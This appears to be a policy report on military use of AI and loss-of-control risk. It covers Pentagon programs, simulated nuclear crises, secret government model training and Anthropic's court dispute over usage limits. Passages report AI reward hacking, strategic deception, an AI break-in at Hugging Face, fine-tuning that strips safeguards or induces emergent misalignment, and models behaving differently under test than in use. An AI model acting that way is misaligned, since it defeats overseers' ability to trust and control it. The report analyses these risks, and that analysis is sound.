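| Custom chatbot on GenAI.mil | Yes | Limited | Little | Mostly unclassified documents |
| Agent Network, as planned | Probably | Yes | Not public | A role in the kill chain |

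No public evidence shows that a US military system has all four properties today. But the department already has broadly capable models, and Agent Network is an official plan to give agents most of the remaining properties.

### Will military AI stay narrow?

There are practical reasons to expect weapons to keep using narrow AI. The largest models run on specialized chips in data centers. A drone can't depend on a data center if the enemy is jamming its radio, so its software has to fit on a small onboard computer. Commanders also want to know what a weapon will do before they launch it. Even Horowitz thinks language models are not ready for autonomous weapons.

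Most of the department's use of language models also seems to be for paperwork. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon is "a world of paper". She expects AI to help with tasks such as filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. Officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

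Limited computing capacity may also favor specialized AI. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said in September that the shortage scared him and that the department needed models of the right size for each job. Carlsmith gives more general reasons why AI might stay specialized. Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need an agent, and the dangers of agents are a reason to build something else.

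The argument about jamming is convincing for weapons but does not apply to headquarters. An agent in a well-connected data center could plan an operation and send instructions to a hundred simple drones. Carlsmith's definition covers this case, because a system with advanced capabilities can consist of many smaller systems working together. The whole network could have all four properties even if every drone remained narrow.

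The department may also run models closer to the fighting. Hegseth's memo calls for more computing power "from datacenters to the edge", meaning equipment in the field. Michael told CNBC that the department had started working with open-source models as well as proprietary ones. A military can run open-source models on its own hardware, without a connection to the company that made them.

Commanders' wish for predictable weapons is a safeguard, but the strategy could weaken it. Under the memo, an AI project's future funding depends mainly on how much people use it and how much it helps the mission. Frequent updates also make AI behavior harder to predict, because an officer who has learned one model's weaknesses may have a different model a month later.

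Most users probably do use AI for paperwork, but takeover risk depends on the most autonomous and best-connected systems. One agent that could direct drones without approval would add more to that risk than half a million people using chatbots to draft memos. Office agents can also gain access to resources. An agent that orders spare parts needs some control over money and supplies, though much less than a battle-management agent might have over weapons.

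Evidence on how AI agents behave gives some reason for concern, but no reason to think that takeover is already possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, judged that current systems could not yet cause a full loss of control. It also found growing evidence of the abilities needed to do so, and cases in which systems had used them to a limited extent.

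*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, looked at how well existing tests support such findings. It found emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The evidence on situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, was highly contested. The review rated the overall case for loss of control as weak, but attributed this to immature testing methods and warned against concluding that the risk was low.

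Some of the evidence, such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, did not come from tests built to provoke bad behavior. An agent with similar skills on a military network could do more damage if it had access to weapons or logistics.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Even if a person approves every attack, an AI system can influence a war through the options it recommends. In Payne's experiment, published in February 2026, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

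The game's rules encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Random accidents could also make a nuclear-level move more severe than the model had chosen. Payne's result therefore shows that models will escalate when doing so helps them win, but not how often they would recommend escalation in a real crisis.

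In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the difference is worrying for testers, because anyone who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought the model far more restrained than it was.

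*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that did not reward escalation. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis that might escalate. In those 76, a model had to choose whether to advise a nuclear-armed country to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

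The researchers put different real countries in the same situations. In some versions, they also wrote that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

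The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The multiple-choice format was a crude imitation of military planning because the models could not ask for more information or suggest consulting an ally. When the researchers repeated a small sample of the escalation prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The experiment also did not test human experts, so it does not show whether they would have been more consistent. The results apply only to the versions tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

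Neither experiment gave a model tools or real authority, so neither tested whether an agent would seek power. They are more relevant to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. A model might advise one officer to threaten a nuclear strike and give different advice to a colleague who asked the same question. Kahn wants the department to train its staff not to trust machines too much, and thinks having several models will help because people can compare their answers. But comparing one answer from each model would not show how much a single model's advice changes when someone asks it the same question again.

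## Whether governments would train frontier AI systems of their own

No government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model of its own. If one did so in secret, outsiders would have no civilian version in which to find flaws.

A government can get a model that outsiders have never seen by modifying a company's model, which costs a small fraction of what training a new one would. The United States has taken some steps in that direction.

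### From buying a model to building one

The simplest option is to use a company's model unchanged. The model can still work with secrets, as German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. When an analyst asks a question, software searches a library of documents that the analyst is cleared to read and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Many such systems then erase the exchange. The model's weights stay the same. An analyst who covers Iraq can't use the system to find out about spies in China, because neither the library nor the model contains that information.

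Tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. A military could tune a model to understand its jargon, or to answer questions about explosives that the public version refuses. If the examples are classified, the tuned model contains some of the secrets, and people without clearance can no longer inspect the training data or, most likely, the model. A state that trains a model from scratch chooses all the data itself, but it has to find the computing power and the researchers.

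Tuning can change a model in unintended ways. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Even harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The tuned model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Both experiments used models that are now old, and an army would presumably choose its examples more carefully. The results are still a good reason to repeat all of a model's tests after tuning, which only people with clearance could do for a classified model.

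### How far the United States has gone

In September 2026, the summary of an article by Vincent referred to "military-tuned frontier AI models". These are the chat tools on GenAI.mil, which the article itself calls "government-tuned". Vincent quotes the department's list of ChatGPT Mil's features, but the list does not establish that OpenAI changed the model's weights. The tools also do not seem to be ahead of civilian AI. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems.

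Better evidence of alteration comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to build prototypes for uses that included "warfighting" and military intelligence. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that those prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on classified networks. All four contracts also provide for the company and the military to exchange data, which is closer to joint development than to buying off-the-shelf software.

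One of the documents, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, calls for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI has also said that it does not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models", according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* The department apparently wanted a model that refused less often, but it is unclear whether it got one.

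A model that refuses less is not necessarily more likely to seek power. Refusals mostly limit what users can do with a model, and some users, such as bomb disposal teams, have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. The larger worry is that retraining a model to refuse less might also change its behavior in unintended ways.

The plan to train on classified data became public in March 2026. The Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. It intended to test the models on unclassified data first, according to The Decoder, which relied on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

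There is no public sign that this training has begun, but Congress has made it easier. The defense law for fiscal 2026 requires the department to set up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where it can experiment with and train AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

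The main obstacle may be the military's secrecy rules. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and people see only what their work requires. A model trained on every compartment might reveal any of those secrets to anyone who asked in the right way. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much." An agency could instead train a separate model for each compartment, but then it would have many models to test, and only a small group of people would be allowed to test each one.

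Israel seems to have gone further. In March 2025, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian that Unit 8200, the country's signals intelligence agency, had built a language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The unit sought about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly because commercial models handled spoken dialects badly. A former military intelligence technologist who led the work had described it publicly at a conference in 2024. It was unclear whether the unit had started using the model. There is no evidence that the model was near the frontier, but it shows that an intelligence agency can train a language model on secret data without telling the public first.

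The public might not hear of a similar American project for some time. The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules. These agreements don't have to appear on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database, as the journalist Jack Poulson found when he looked into a contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command.

### Could a state hide a frontier training run?

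The US government already owns enough computing power to train what California would call a frontier model. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,544 processors. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the level of precision normally used to train AI. If training used 40% of that capacity, which is optimistic for a machine built to simulate nuclear weapons, the time needed to reach California's threshold would be:

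10^26 ÷ (44,544 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days.

The laboratory would have to stop most of its other work on El Capitan for two months, and the model would still not match the best commercial ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. On the same assumptions, El Capitan would need almost 11 months to perform that many operations.

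The table applies the same calculation to two larger systems, Colossus and Solstice. Colossus is xAI's data center in Memphis, shown as it stood in March 2025. The Department of Energy announced Solstice in October 2025 as a joint project with the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle.

| System | Run by or for | AI chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 44,544 | About 9 weeks |
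| Solstice, as announced | Argonne National Laboratory | 100,000 | About 2 weeks |
| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI | 200,000 | About 2 weeks |

Solstice would match the Colossus of early 2025 with half as many chips because its chips are newer, but companies have built much larger sites since then. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A government that wanted to keep up would have to buy chips on Solstice's scale again every year or two.

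Cost alone would not stop the United States from training a frontier AI system of its own. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at about $7 billion. That is 35 times the maximum value of each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies, but the country spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence. A secret program could fit in that budget, although some members of Congress would normally have to know about it.

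Electricity and chips are harder to hide. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in early 2025. Supplying and cooling a site that size takes large power lines or generators, and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of private data centers, and a foreign intelligence service could do at least as well. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and many people would handle an order for 100,000.

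Satellite images can't show what a data center is computing. A government could rent part of a publicly known commercial site and secretly train a model there. Suppliers can also keep quiet, as Amazon has done while running a classified cloud for US intelligence agencies for more than a decade. The training run would probably be easier to hide from the public than from China, which could use spies to find out about it.

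The shortage of researchers who know how to train a frontier model may be the tightest limit. Many of those in the United States were born abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had come from China than from the United States. Foreign citizens generally can't get a security clearance, and even Americans may wait months for one. A government project hiring its own team would also compete with some of the highest salaries in the world.

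All of this makes a wholly governmental program less likely than one that uses a company's researchers, chips and buildings. The difference matters legally because a company that trains a model remains a developer under the state laws even if the Pentagon is its only customer. Tuning an existing model is much easier to hide than training one from scratch. It can take few chips and a small team, and the government could start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so no company would need to know.

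### Proposals for a state-led program

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence first among its recommendations. It wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data center companies long-term contracts and funding, and the Pentagon to give AI the highest priority for scarce supplies. The commission's version would have relied on private companies, as Aschenbrenner's does, and it did not propose a secret laboratory staffed by civil servants.

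In the defense law for fiscal 2026, Congress required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. The legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain that senior Pentagon officials are to use the committee to write policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and for reducing its risks. The committee's job does not include training models, though it could one day recommend that the Pentagon build its own.

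The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to state-led AI development. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models for science on it and build agents that can test hypotheses. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. In December 2025, it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

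So far, Genesis is a public program with scientific goals. A model that predicts how materials behave poses little takeover risk, and the commercial partners supply the general-purpose models. But the platform could also support other work. Its large computers, government data and laboratories that already do classified research are most of what a secret program would need.

Talk of public ownership of AI companies grew during 2026 but did not lead to public control. In June, Trump welcomed the idea of making Americans partners in AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026), which quotes him as saying "It would be a beautiful thing". In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed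 a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). On November 1, when stakes were still only a prospect, Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026) warned that they would concentrate power in Washington.

A 5% stake would not let the government direct OpenAI's research, though it might make officials less eager to restrict a company whose success earned the Treasury money. Some people outside government support full nationalization. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman called for it in October, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs (Ackerman (2026), *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). The administration has not adopted the idea. According to Fortune, Trump said in the fall that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which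 the industry would largely police itself. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created soon afterward, includes Emil Michael, but its announced duties do not include building models.

A government can also have more advanced AI than the public if a company gives it a model before release. In May 2026, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, before its public release (Breaking Defense (2026)). At the time, the administration was trying to ban Anthropic from government work. During such early access, outside users can't find the model's faults before the government does. Unlike a government laboratory, however, Anthropic still has duties under California law.

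### China

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can download and alter without needing permission. Much of the evidence that it does comes from research papers, patents and procurement notices, which are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it uses.

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, a chatbot built on an American model, Meta's Llama. Researchers at institutions that included the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, described it in a 2024 paper, according to James Pomfret and Jessie Pang of Reuters. The researchers had tuned a version of Llama to answer military questions, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small data set by the standards of language models. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it in China. The paper did not establish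 that any unit used ChatBIT in the field.

By 2025, Chinese researchers were relying more on Chinese models. Reuters found a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company's open-weight model, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not confirm that the products it found were in service, and companies and universities that want military money have reasons to exaggerate.

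A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek did not respond, and the official gave little public evidence. DeepSeek's model weights are free to download, so a military product that uses them does not by itself prove that the company cooperated.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and talent. In practice it looks more like an effort to widen the pool of suppliers than a system in which every Chinese company works for the PLA, as American politicians sometimes describe it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were the leading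 suppliers, but 1,560 organizations won at least one contract, and nearly three-quarters of those that won more than one reported no state ownership.

The PLA has to buy from many small firms, so it does not simply command the whole technology industry. But Chinese companies have less freedom than American ones to refuse the government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a company could hardly sue the government over limits on military use, as Anthropic has done in the United States.

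Computing power limits China more than it limits the United States. In Pilz and colleagues' data for early 2025, China had about 15% of the world's known AI supercomputing capacity, and the United States had about 75%. US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China. A PLA program to train a frontier model from scratch would therefore take scarce chips away from the companies whose models the PLA can already download.

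Chinese military experts worry about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology read 59 of their Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the experts doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war and complained about poor data, weak networks and too little testing. American officers have similar concerns, but the articles don't show whether Chinese commanders act on theirs.

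The PLA's classified purchases do not appear in public notices, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power it has or whether it is training a large model of its own. They also do not know how it tests the models it alters or who could order a unit to stop using one. China's rules on generative AI would not require the PLA to give this information to a civilian regulator.

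## Whether an AI supplier can hold a military to safety limits

Where no civilian regulator can inspect how a military uses AI, the company that supplies the model might still limit that use through its contract or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic tried to keep two limits in its terms for the Pentagon. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk and, within seven months, moved most of its classified work to other suppliers.

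### How the dispute developed

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret projects, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

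Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that Claude could in principle identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon, all without human involvement, and that the second ban was meant to prevent this.

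In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked Anthropic's concerns to the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested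 there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The act gives the government powers over private industry for national defense. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

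The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. He formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws, and that week the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. Michael, who was still negotiating, emailed Amodei on March 4, "I think we are very close here."

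### Who should decide

The Pentagon argued that a private company must not control lawful military operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By this account, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's power to forbid these uses, though it had no plans for them.

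Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander under missile attack would hardly have time to call a company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure what its systems will do.

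Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. He based Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the consequences of a mistake.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance concerned the law as well as reliability. Amodei wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, US agencies can buy some location data from commercial brokers. Human analysts can study only a small part of it, but an AI system might use it to track millions of people. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

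Anthropic's claim to set limits is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer may know about faults in its model that a customer has not found, and engineers often refuse to approve a product for uses it cannot handle. How much the government may learn about its citizens is a political question on which Anthropic has no special authority. But if Congress has not updated the law, a promise to use AI lawfully does not resolve the company's objection to surveillance.

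### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two laws send challenges to different courts. Section 3252, a defense procurement law, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on March 26. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the label and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. But on April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military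 conflict". MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government had first warned that the company might shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivery, and the government did not contradict this. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin found no reason to expect sabotage and concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing them. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

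On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion. She wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" and that the majority's reading would force Anthropic's replacement to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, also describes the ruling as a potential means of coercing contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

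The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so both courts can be right about the statutes, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, citing among other evidence that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If the D.C. Circuit is right, even a supplier that never criticizes the government in public could be excluded for insisting on a limit.

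The fear of secret changes to a model has some technical basis. Lin relied on evidence that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it, but a model could behave well during tests and differently in use. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are also black boxes, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect. If the Pentagon's tests cannot detect a change that a supplier hid, they may also miss dangerous behavior that nobody intended.

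On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

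For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's ruling sets aside the one under section 3252. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon would finish moving its classified work off Claude by the end of the month. A final victory in court would not restore the two limits, because Lin also made clear that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

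### The terms other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. In May, OpenAI, Google and six others accepted "lawful operational use". The Pentagon's announcement, as DefenseScoop reported it, includes that phrase but not the terms of each contract, so the eight companies may have accepted different conditions.

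More is known about OpenAI's terms than about Google's. Besides the disputed wording about refusals, OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since he runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company.

A lawful-use term still limits the customer, since a strike that deliberately targets civilians would break the contract as well as the law of war. But the term adds little to the military's existing duties. It also changes with the law, so a new statute that permitted more surveillance would loosen the contract without anyone renegotiating it. By contrast, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have stayed the same whatever Congress did.

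Both kinds of term are hard for a supplier to enforce on a classified network. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. Its limits depended on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them, and perhaps on the threat of withholding the next model. That threat is weak when competitors can replace the supplier within months, and it is expensive to carry out. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

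### Which safeguards survive delivery

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values and refuse certain requests, runs separate software that monitors for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Lin's account of Claude Gov shows how these protections change on a military network.

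| Safeguard | Claude Gov after delivery | Who controls it then |
|---|---|---|
| Values and refusals from training | Remain in the model's weights | Nobody, until a new version replaces the model |
| Monitoring software | Records risk scores but cannot block anything | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Remains in the contract | The Pentagon decides whether to comply |
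| Repair of a fault | Requires a newly trained model | Anthropic supplies it; the Pentagon tests and approves it |
| Emergency shutdown | Anthropic cannot do it | The Pentagon |

Training is the only one of the three layers that remains fully in place after a model is delivered to a closed network. It also restricts users whether or not they have read the contract. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals inconvenienced disease researchers, but a similar refusal might stop an official from misusing the model on a network that no outsider can see.

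The military can influence a model's training before delivery. It can ask for a version that refuses fewer requests, reject one that refuses too many, or buy from another supplier. If it has the weights, it may also be able to retrain the model itself.

Monitoring can continue after delivery. The Pentagon could run software that blocks dangerous requests and share the results with the supplier, or supplier staff with security clearances could operate the model for the Pentagon. Both options need the Pentagon's consent, and the second would give the supplier more of the access that the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's case.

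### What upstream rules can reach

Upstream regulation, which applies to the developer instead of the user, helps a military customer most when it improves the model before delivery. If a developer finds during testing that a model deceives its users, and retrains it until it stops, every buyer of that version benefits, including a military that the law exempts.

Rules that apply after release work less well on a closed network, because a developer can report only the incidents it discovers. If Claude Gov disabled a safeguard on a classified system, Anthropic would not know unless the Pentagon told it. Even if Anthropic found out, it could only train a new version and ask the Pentagon to install it.

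The safety properties that matter most for takeover risk are those trained into the model, such as honesty toward its operators and readiness to be shut down. Military customers have little reason to refuse these properties, because no commander wants a system that disobeys. They may, however, want to use the model in ways the supplier forbids. Training the model to stop refusing those uses might also weaken its other safeguards.

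The D.C. Circuit's ruling could give suppliers a reason to remove safety limits from their models. The court cited the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, and past refusals of government requests, as support for treating the model as a security risk. The ruling does not make safety training unacceptable in itself, since the case also involved a contract dispute and the Pentagon still buys from OpenAI, which says its models keep their safety training. But a cautious supplier might now build fewer limits into a military version of its model.

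The Pentagon could not avoid a legal requirement on all developers by switching American suppliers, as it can with Anthropic's own limits. A state could hardly use such a requirement to ban autonomous weapons, but it would have a better chance with a general rule that developers test whether their models deceive their operators or resist shutdown. Those tests would still cover only the version the company delivered.

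## The rules militaries set for their own AI

Armed forces not covered by civilian AI safety laws still follow rules, but they or their governments write most of those rules. How far such a rule could replace outside regulation depends on whether it covers general-purpose models and loss of control, whether it is binding, who checks compliance, and whether whoever issued it can waive it. The most detailed rules cover weapons, while the language models and agents on military networks mostly fall under general principles.

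### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. According to FAS's *Weapons Autonomy*, the directive was meant to limit failures that could lead a weapon to attack something by mistake. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*). Horowitz, who oversaw that revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

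Under the 2023 version, every weapon with some autonomy must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person does not have to approve each attack, and the phrase has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

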